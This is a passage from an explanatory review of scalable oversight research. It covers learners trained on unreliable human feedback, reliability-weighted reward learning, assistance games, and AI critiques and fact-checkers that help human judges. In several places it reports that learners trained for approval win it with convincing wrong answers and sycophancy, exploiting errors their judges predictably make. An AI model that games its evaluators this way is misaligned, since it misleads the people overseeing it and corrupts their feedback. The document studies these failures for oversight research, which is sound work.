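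This loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", but they cite evidence for several of its parts. People who rely on automation for a long time lose some of the skills they need to take over from it. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents sometimes treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also prefer sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones, and trust them more. Wen and colleagues' experiment adds some support for the last step, since optimising for approval made wrong answers harder to catch.

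None of this evidence covers the whole loop. Fatigue could also do less damage than the hypothesis suggests. A supervisor tired enough to approve everything rewards good and bad plans equally, so the agent learns nothing from the approvals, but they do not make it worse. The loop requires tired people to favour particular kinds of plan, such as fluent ones. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an agent, one on approvals from the start of supervisors' shifts and the other on approvals from the end. They would then plant errors in both agents' work and have rested supervisors review it. If the supervisors caught fewer errors in the second agent's work, that would be the first direct evidence for the loop.

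### Which errors average out and which ones pay

The weak-to-strong results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues because the learners were doing different things. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student labelled a fixed set of questions. It could copy its teacher's mistakes, but it could not search for new answers that the teacher would wrongly accept. In RLHF, the learner writes the answers, and training reinforces whatever earns approval. Burns and colleagues measured only how well the student predicted people's preferences, and did not go on to train a chatbot on its predictions.

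A student is most likely to discard errors that it finds hard to predict. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for a simple class of learners that fit a weighted sum of fixed features. They split the teacher's mean squared error into a part I that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part F that it cannot represent and filters out. If A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels, then:

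teacher's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

The student beats its teacher exactly when F is greater than A. In one example, the teachers' average error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the teachers' largest mistakes. A teacher's accuracy therefore does not determine what the student will learn. Large language models are far more complicated than these learners, but the result fits the finding by Burns and colleagues that students did better when their teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

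Human misconceptions probably belong mostly to I, because models have read so much human writing. The low PGR for predicting people's preferences is consistent with this. But preferences are also partly a matter of taste, and the teachers in that experiment were small models rather than people.

A learner will exploit a judge's predictable error only if doing so is rewarded more than giving the right answer. When Fluri and colleagues gave the learner and the reward model the whole story, the learner could win approval by being right, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. When neither had the information, a right answer won no more approval than a convincing wrong one. A learner that knows more than its judge falls between these cases, since it can find the right answer but the judge may not recognise it. Its behaviour then depends on how often the judge prefers a right answer to the most convincing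 wrong one and, as Gao's curves suggest, on how long training continues.

Developers cannot tell from the teacher's labels alone whether a student trained on them will do better or worse than the teacher. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs and all the teachers' labels are identical. When the student is trained on the first teacher's labels, its error is 1 point higher than that teacher's in one situation and 3 points lower in the other. Distinguishing the two requires some correct answers from another source. Li and Cai prove that a fairly small number can be enough, but someone must be able to supply them.

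## Learners that estimate how reliable their teacher is

A learner that could estimate which of its teacher's judgments are reliable could give less weight to the rest. Several methods try to do this, changing how the learner interprets feedback without changing the teacher. COACH can handle a teacher whose standard shifts, but it assumes that the feedback still ranks the actions correctly. The methods below allow for teachers who sometimes get the ranking wrong.

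### The reliability parameter

Most of these methods assume a *noisily rational* teacher, who usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. If answers A and B have values r_A and r_B, such a teacher prefers A with probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r_A) / (exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap in value multiplied by β, the teacher's reliability. A teacher with β = 0 guesses at random. If A is 1 point better than B, a teacher with β = 0.2 picks A 55% of the time, and one with β = 2.2 picks A 90% of the time.

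Standard RLHF uses the same β for every rater. According to *PEBS* (2026), standard RLHF also discards the record of who gave each label, so the reward model fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual one. Some researchers give each rater their own β, but Liu and colleagues point out that this still treats a rater as equally reliable in every context. A cardiologist may be very reliable on heart rhythms and no better than chance on tax law.

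Ignoring such differences can produce a wrong ranking even when most judges are right on each comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst, but C's flaws are much easier to see next to B than next to A. If judges compare each pair equally often and prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, then B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these comparisons therefore ranks B first, however many labels are collected.

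### Two teachers who disagree

Suppose a learner has no opinion about which of two answers is right. A strong teacher, who is right 90% of the time, picks A, and a weak teacher, who is right 55% of the time, picks B. If their errors are independent, the learner should weight each vote by the log-odds that it is right, ln(p/(1 − p)). The strong teacher's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the weak teacher's 0.20. A leads by 2.00, so the probability that A is right is 1/(1 + e^−2.00), or 0.88. Eleven weak teachers would all have to vote for B to outweigh the strong one.

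If the learner wrongly believes that the weak teacher is right 95% of the time, that teacher's vote has a weight of 2.94, and the learner's probability for A falls to 0.32. The learner will then side with the weak teacher whenever the two teachers disagree, and will be wrong in 88% of those cases. A bad estimate of reliability can be worse than none, since a learner that treated the teachers as equals and tossed a coin would be wrong in only half of those cases.

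A learner could easily overestimate its teacher's reliability if it relies on an estimate from early in training. The teacher might be right 95% of the time about a beginner's clumsy answers but only 55% of the time about the subtler answers that the learner gives later. A small test can also mislead the learner. On 20 questions, a teacher who is right 55% of the time could plausibly score anywhere from about 35% to 75%.

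A teacher who is right only 45% of the time has negative log-odds of being right, so the learner should count that teacher's vote as evidence for the other answer. Many models require β to be zero or more, which lets the learner ignore a teacher who is reliably wrong but not learn from the teacher's errors.

### Teachers with different specialities

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) measured how much a learner gains from asking the right teacher. They simulated four teachers, each reliable about a different range of behaviour and more erratic outside it. The teachers compared clips of a learner balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The table shows average final scores over five runs, with standard deviations.

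| How the learner chose teachers and clips | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable teacher for each pair | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable teacher, pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable teacher, pairs both similar and informative | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing similar clips makes it more likely that both fall within one teacher's speciality, but the learner may learn little from very similar clips. Asking the most reliable teacher clearly improves scores for walking, but scores for pole balancing vary so much that any gain across the five runs could be due to chance.

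The learner was given each teacher's true reliability, β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede won't be feasible with real people. Their results therefore show how much a learner gains from knowing reliability exactly, at least when teachers' errors are random. They report that early attempts to estimate reliability suggested that doing so would be difficult.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates teacher reliability and reward together, updating each in turn and letting reliability vary with context. It also calculates a margin of error for the reward, so a system choosing among several answers can pick the one with the highest lower bound on reward. This avoids answers whose high scores rest on doubtful feedback.

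Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to set β separately for each comparison. The model estimates the probability D that a known cognitive bias explains the person's choice, and the method then sets:

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. Because D depends on the answer the person chose, the method does not penalise people who answer a trick question correctly.

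Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger well-known fallacies, such as thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated judges who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the method still preferred the biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it. The language model sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards, and the researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct this, so the method still depends on having some correct answers. It would probably also do worse on mistakes that nobody has catalogued.

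### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal. Whenever the person acts, the assistant calculates how likely that action would have been under each goal and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, taking into account what it might learn later.

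Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to want a wall three or four blocks high. It builds four, and the person breaks the top one. If people do this 80% of the time when the wall is too high and 5% of the time by accident when the height is right, the probability that the person wants three blocks rises to 0.80/0.85, or 94%. If they broke blocks by accident 40% of the time, it would rise only to 67%. The assistant needs a model of the person's mistakes to know how much to infer from a correction.

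In RLHF, a learner can earn reward by fooling the person who judges its work. An assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by doing this, because it treats the person's approval only as evidence about the goal, and fooling the person would corrupt that evidence. This protection depends on how accurately the assistant models the person. If it overrates the person's ability to notice faults, it will take their silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

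### When inferring beats obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which a person gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. The person is noisily rational, so they sometimes give mistaken orders, and the robot infers their preferences from all their orders so far. If someone has ordered black coffee 50 times and then asks for sugar, the robot may conclude that the latest order was a mistake.

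They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind earns at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys, and earns more unless the person always gives the best order. A robot that always obeys can never make better decisions than the person giving the orders. The less rational the person is, the greater the other robot's eventual advantage, though it learns more slowly from noisier orders.

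The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, the person may have wanted the sugar for a guest, but the robot's model doesn't include guests. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually gained the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward models that are too complex rather than too simple.

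Misjudging how reliable the person is can be harmless. A robot that picks the preferences that best explain the person's orders will act the same way whatever reliability it assumes, because a wrong value scales all the inferred preferences equally. A robot that also has prior beliefs about those preferences can go wrong, because the assumed reliability determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior beliefs. The mistake is also only harmless when the robot learns from one person whose reliability never changes. With the two teachers above, the learner's mistake changed the weight of one vote relative to the other, which reversed the verdict.

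One proposed safeguard has the robot obey its first ten orders and check how many make sense under preferences it can represent. If too many don't, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run. But someone who makes consistent, intelligible errors, such as a judge who always prefers confident answers, would pass the check, because their orders look like those of a person with different preferences.

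### An assistant that helps people build houses

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct block earns a point, and each incorrect block loses one.

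A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do little or nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict both the blueprint and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to plan. Working with a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% of the house and cut that number to 241.

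Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove similar ones.

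Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models and found that the choice made a large difference. Two of the models assumed people act more or less optimally, and one of these was an approximation of the noisily rational model. These two were the worst at predicting what real people did and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players.

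This is good evidence that assistance games can work with real people, but it doesn't show how they work with weak judges. The participants had the blueprint and could see at once if a block was wrong. During training, the simulation scored every block against the true blueprint, so the assistant never depended on anyone's judgment. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having an equally powerful language model judge whether the assistant has completed the task, but that model might miss the same errors the assistant does.

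In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid asking for feedback. They train a coding assistant on existing text to increase the user's ability to bring about changes, leaving the important decisions to the user. The assistant raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with one trained by imitation. This method doesn't rely on feedback from an unreliable teacher, but a user who can't evaluate the resulting program may still make bad decisions.

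### What the judge thinks happened

A judge may give bad feedback because they are wrong about what the learner did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré propose interpreting the feedback as a judgment of what the judge believes happened. For example, when people praised a simulated robot whose hand only appeared to be grasping an object, the learner should have concluded that they liked grasping.

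They describe behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree, and assume that its value is the sum of the features' values. The judge applies the same values to the features they believe are present. One of their examples concerns programs that may contain a security hole. Suppose a judge gives 5 points to a program they think is valid and safe, and −3 to a valid program in which they notice a hole. A learner that knows these beliefs can work out that validity is worth 5 points and a hole −8. If the first program contained a hole that the judge missed, the learner can correct that program's score from 5 to −3.

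This works only if the judge sometimes notices a security hole. If they never do, the learner can't infer from their scores how much they dislike holes, and a reward that favours insecure programs would fit the feedback equally well. More generally, the feedback must include examples in which the judge recognises each kind of flaw, though they don't need to understand every answer.

The learner also has to know what the judge believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal activity to represent both the real features and the judge's beliefs. To simulate a less capable judge, developers could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, weaker version of it. Lang and Forré call this proposal preliminary and have not tested it. A model told to imitate a person might write what that person would write while its internal activity still represents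 a flaw the person would miss.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

These methods try to infer what people want from behaviour that also reflects their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

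Suppose a judge keeps choosing confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones. The judge may want right answers and mistake confidence for knowledge, or may want confident answers. The judge could also dislike confidence and always choose the opposite of what they want. All these explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices won't distinguish them. The formula for the noisily rational teacher has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

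Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The claim that people are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do is very simple, and so is the claim that they want nothing and just happen to behave that way. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic account also gives an equally simple explanation of the same behavior, with the opposite preferences.

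Xing applies the objection to RLHF. In this model, the log-odds of a judge's choice are:

η + β × (difference in value)

Here η is a default tendency, such as favouring the longer answer, and β is how closely the judge attends to the difference that matters. With a suitable η for each comparison, any set of values fits any set of labels. Even without default tendencies, a judge with a tenth of the β has to give about a hundred times as many labels to show which answer is better.

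Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Building such assumptions into a learner could rule out the absurd explanations. For instance, requiring β to be positive rules out the explanation that a person always chooses the opposite of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that when the person is still learning the task, weak assumptions are enough to infer only which action they prefer in each situation, while assuming noisy rationality makes it possible to estimate the whole reward function with a known margin of error. But the Minecraft results suggest that noisy rationality can describe real people poorly.

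According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), stronger assumptions reduce the error that researchers can measure, but if they are false, they may introduce a larger error that researchers can't measure.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes another approach, which is to study people's mistakes on tasks where researchers already know the right answer. This avoids the objection only if people make the same kinds of mistakes on other tasks. That is doubtful when the learner outperforms its teachers, because the tasks with known answers will often be the easier ones. Xing suggests using response times and eye movements as additional evidence. A judge who approves a long proof after two seconds has probably not checked it, but even an hour of checking can miss an error.

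These replies show that learners can estimate how reliable a judge is if they have some evidence besides the judge's verdicts. More verdicts from the same judge can't replace that evidence.

### No test yet with people judging stronger systems

None of these studies tests its method on people judging a system stronger than themselves. The closest is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, since some voters were probably less knowledgeable than the chatbots. The votes contained more cycles than chance would explain. In a cycle, A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but C does better against A than any single ranking allows. Either uneven attention or differences in taste would produce such cycles, and Xing had no answer key to tell them apart. Xing also did not train a learner on the votes.

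Researchers could use a sandwiching design to test whether reliability estimates carry over to answers that non-experts cannot properly assess. They would estimate each non-expert's reliability from the easier questions, then train one model on verdicts weighted by those estimates and another on the unweighted verdicts. If the weighted model did better on the hard questions, the estimates would have carried over. If it did worse, the likely reason would be that the people who do well on easy questions are not the most reliable on hard ones.

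## AI critiques and other help for human judges

Besides estimating how reliable a judge is, developers can try to improve the judge's verdicts by having an AI system help. This *AI assistance* can be a list of possible flaws in an answer, a set of relevant web pages, or a chatbot that the judge can question.

People often judge better with AI critiques and similar help than without them. But if the AI system judges even better by itself, developers could drop the person and use the AI's verdicts. Assistance counters the decline of human feedback only if the person and the AI together judge better than either does alone, or if the person contributes something the AI lacks. Testing this requires measuring the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

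### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating critiques people had written (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

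People then looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. When the model had also written the summaries, people working alone found flaws in 54% of them and gave the summaries an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, they found flaws in 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9.

People may find more faults with AI help only because they accept false criticisms. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some writers plant a flaw that was hard to detect. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers considered about the same share of people's criticisms valid in both cases (73% alone, 71% with help). The help therefore improved people's judgement, but they still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

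The experiment did not test the model judging alone, so it can't show whether people added anything. People edited only 15% of the model's critiques they used, which suggests that much of the gain came from the model.

Critiques can also leave out problems the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. For summaries, the first method chose better answers, so the model's estimates contained information that its critiques did not.

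This gap did not shrink in more capable models, but it reversed for adding numbers and for reading-comprehension questions. Part of the gap may come from judgments that are impossible to put into a critique. For example, a model might rate an answer as suspect because it resembles the work of careless writers, without detecting any particular mistake.

More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. This is encouraging because it suggests that AI help for judges could keep pace with the learner. However, Saunders and colleagues caution that they have no strong reason to think the trend is general, and it was less clear on their other tasks.

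### Bugs found and bugs invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in programs. For most of the training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, described each bug, then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it.

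In one example, a program is supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's location starts with "/safedir", which is also true of files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT's comment explains that someone could get past the check by giving a folder a similar name.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the AI critique to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because some didn't know the specialised libraries involved.

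More thorough critiques also contain more invented bugs. CriticGPT generates a number of critiques of each program and chooses the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false alarms and trivial complaints. Developers therefore have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra bug caught.

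Human reviewers can improve this trade-off. When they started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments but less often added their own. These human-AI pairs caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. The reviewers mainly helped by recognising false alarms, an ability the AI lacked. They did little to stop real bugs getting through, and approving a buggy program is the mistake that does the most harm in training.

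### People who could question a chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions and questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. They could ask a chatbot anything, but it often made mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, repeated the idea with two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, because they wanted topics that participants knew little about. In their first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot. In the second, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Participants in both studies knew that the AI was usually but not always right.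 It was right on three questions in four.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Questions about long stories (Bowman and colleagues) | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Specialist questions, with a chatbot (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Specialist questions, with online research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 74% |

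In the 2022 experiment, people with the chatbot clearly beat both people alone and the chatbot alone. In the first 2025 study, people with the chatbot did significantly worse than the chatbot alone. In the second 2025 study, all three did about equally well.

The 2022 result comes from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five, but on each task they removed one person who outperformed the chatbot without help. They also showed people the correct answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. People also became overconfident. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached its maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

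Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. The data don't prove this, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

This strategy could produce the whole gain, however. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they instead take the chatbot's answer to every question they don't know, and it is right on 66% of those, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.66, or about 81%. That is more than the pairs scored, and it doesn't require the person to notice any of the chatbot's mistakes. The advantage over the chatbot alone would disappear once the chatbot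 knew everything the person knew.

The results from the stories are better evidence that people can check an AI's answers. Conversation length made no difference there, and participants described asking the chatbot for quotations and then searching for them in the story.

Some of Recchia's participants caught the chatbot's mistakes too. In 72 conversations, people chose the right answer to a question that the chatbot had got wrong when the researchers first asked. In 20 of these, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. But this technique depends on the chatbot contradicting itself, and a more capable model may give consistent wrong answers.

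### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The freelancers could use the whole internet to check the AI's answers, yet after their research they were more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms four of the five claims in an argument may conclude that the fifth is also true, even though the answer depends on it. Participants in the second wave of the study earned an extra $15 for every correct answer, but the effect remained.

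Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions made no significant difference overall (73% accuracy with them, 74% without) and slightly lowered accuracy in the first wave. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help, so better ones might have improved accuracy.

We can't be sure how much seeing the AI's answer first lowered people's scores. Only ten people did their research without seeing it, and the experimenters had not assigned them at random. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. A larger experiment could randomly assign people to see the AI's answer before or after their own research.

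### Why pairs often do worse than the AI alone

The disappointing results with specialist questions are not unusual. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI systems together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. In the studies from 2022 and 2023, there was no overall difference.

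Human-AI pairs tended to gain when they were creating content and lose when they were making decisions, and judging an answer is a decision. Pairs also tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A judge whose learner has become more capable will often be working with an AI that is better than the judge.

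A weaker judge can make an AI's answers less accurate. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person who can't tell which answers are wrong overrules it on a tenth of the questions. Only 10% of the overruled answers end up right, so overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong.

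### Giving people the cases they judge better

People can still help a more accurate AI if there is a way to find the cases they judge better than it does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from the Gemini model's answers. They took the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the ground truth.

Their AI fact-checker, also based on a Gemini model, splits a sentence into separate claims and searches the web. It then selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the majority verdict. They measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

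The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest was right 89.3% of the time, significantly better than the AI alone.

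The gain is the share of cases that go to people, multiplied by how much better they are at those cases:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

The gain would disappear if the AI became as accurate as the people on the cases it was unsure about. The measured gain may also be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure it.

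This method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, because people never review the mistakes it makes with high confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that audit patients' records while people review the cases the AI is least suited to settle alone. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

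### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for people with no help and with two of the nine kinds. The figure of about 45% follows from the others in its row, as the researchers did not report it.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | Overall |
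|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The quotations came from the AI, which judged about 60.5% of these sentences correctly, yet people with this help were more accurate than both the AI and unassisted people.

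Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. This is *over-reliance*, in which people trust an AI's wrong answer and do worse than they would have alone. It happened even though everyone had seen warnings that the AI could be wrong. In a separate test, a bonus for accurate work did not reduce it.

The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who had the search results and quotations, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But the two sets of votes came from different rounds of the study. People from earlier rounds could join the assisted one, so some of the assisted voters had already practised the task.

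People improved a great deal with practice. In a later round, unassisted people individually judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round, and combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. Practice could therefore explain a good part of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. In the later round, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

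The best kind of help depends on the judge's skill, so it may have to change as the judge improves. For judging tasks that people do repeatedly, training the judges may help at least as much as giving them an assistant.

### Mistakes that the helper shares

An assistant may make the same mistakes as the learner, especially if both are versions of one model. It would then make the judge more confident in those wrong answers.

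In the earlier example, which uses the error correlations that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana measured, two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, and both accept 9.8% of them. If one is the learner and the other the helper, the helper will accept 9.8/20, or 49%, of the false claims that the learner accepts, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. Choosing a helper from another family would lower this only to 41%. A helper can therefore be much worse at catching a particular learner's mistakes than its average accuracy suggests.

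A helper that shares many of the learner's errors can still be useful. Saunders and colleagues had a model critique summaries, including some it had written itself, and its critiques helped people find more flaws in those. Recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. A helper can also bring in outside information, as DeepMind's fact-checker did when it quoted web pages. A person can read the quotation and reach a different verdict from the AI, but an explanation based on the AI's own mistaken belief gives them much less evidence to judge by.

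People's errors also overlap with the AI's. In DeepMind's study, unassisted people were right about 71.3% of the uncertain sentences that the AI judged correctly but only 61.5% of those it got wrong, so some sentences were evidently hard for both.

When researchers plant bugs in code, they know where the bugs are, so they can see which ones both human reviewers and an AI critic miss. Errors that a model makes by itself are harder to use this way. In their tests on ChatGPT's own errors, McAleese and colleagues used only errors that people had already caught, so the tests excluded any that everyone had overlooked. CriticGPT did find hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless", but nobody knows how many errors they and CriticGPT both missed.

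In experiments with AI models as judges, Elasky and colleagues found that critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

### Smaller parts and critiques of critiques

If a critique is too difficult to judge, another AI system could criticise it. Saunders and colleagues propose this as a later step, and it fits the research programme of Leike and colleagues, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. This approach makes sense only if critiques are easier to judge than the answers they criticise.

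The early evidence for that assumption is weak. People comparing two critiques of a summary agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but these figures don't suggest that critiques were easier to judge. McAleese and colleagues found that people agreed more about critiques of code when they had a description of the bug, which a judge looking for an unknown bug would not have.

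Developers could also break an answer into parts small enough to check. Recchia and colleagues tried an automated version of this on specialist questions. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a question and split its answer into separate facts, a fact-checking program looked each one up on the web, and Claude used the results to reach a final answer. These final answers were no more accurate than those a model gave when asked directly.

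One limitation of the approach is that an answer can be wrong even if every fact in it is right. For instance, a legal argument might quote three genuine rules and overlook a fourth that decides the case. Someone has to check how the answer fits together, which may be the hardest part of the task.

### From better verdicts to a better learner

Saunders and colleagues suggested in 2022 training a model on people's assisted evaluations as the next step. None of the experiments above trained such a model and tested whether it was better. McAleese and colleagues trained a better critic, but did not use its help to train a better code-writing model. DeepMind measured only the accuracy of the verdicts.

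Recchia and colleagues tried to teach models how successful judges work. They showed GPT-3.5 the chatbot conversations of 192 participants, one participant at a time, and each time told it to imitate that person's way of questioning the chatbot on 72 new questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 75% without any conversations and 84.9% with those of the participant whose examples helped most. Because 84.9% was the best of 192 results, some of the improvement may have been luck.

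They also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of online research by the two most accurate people in the second study, both of whom had worked without seeing the AI's answers. The trained model then wrote similar records for new questions, but GPT-4o was no more accurate when given these records than when asked directly.

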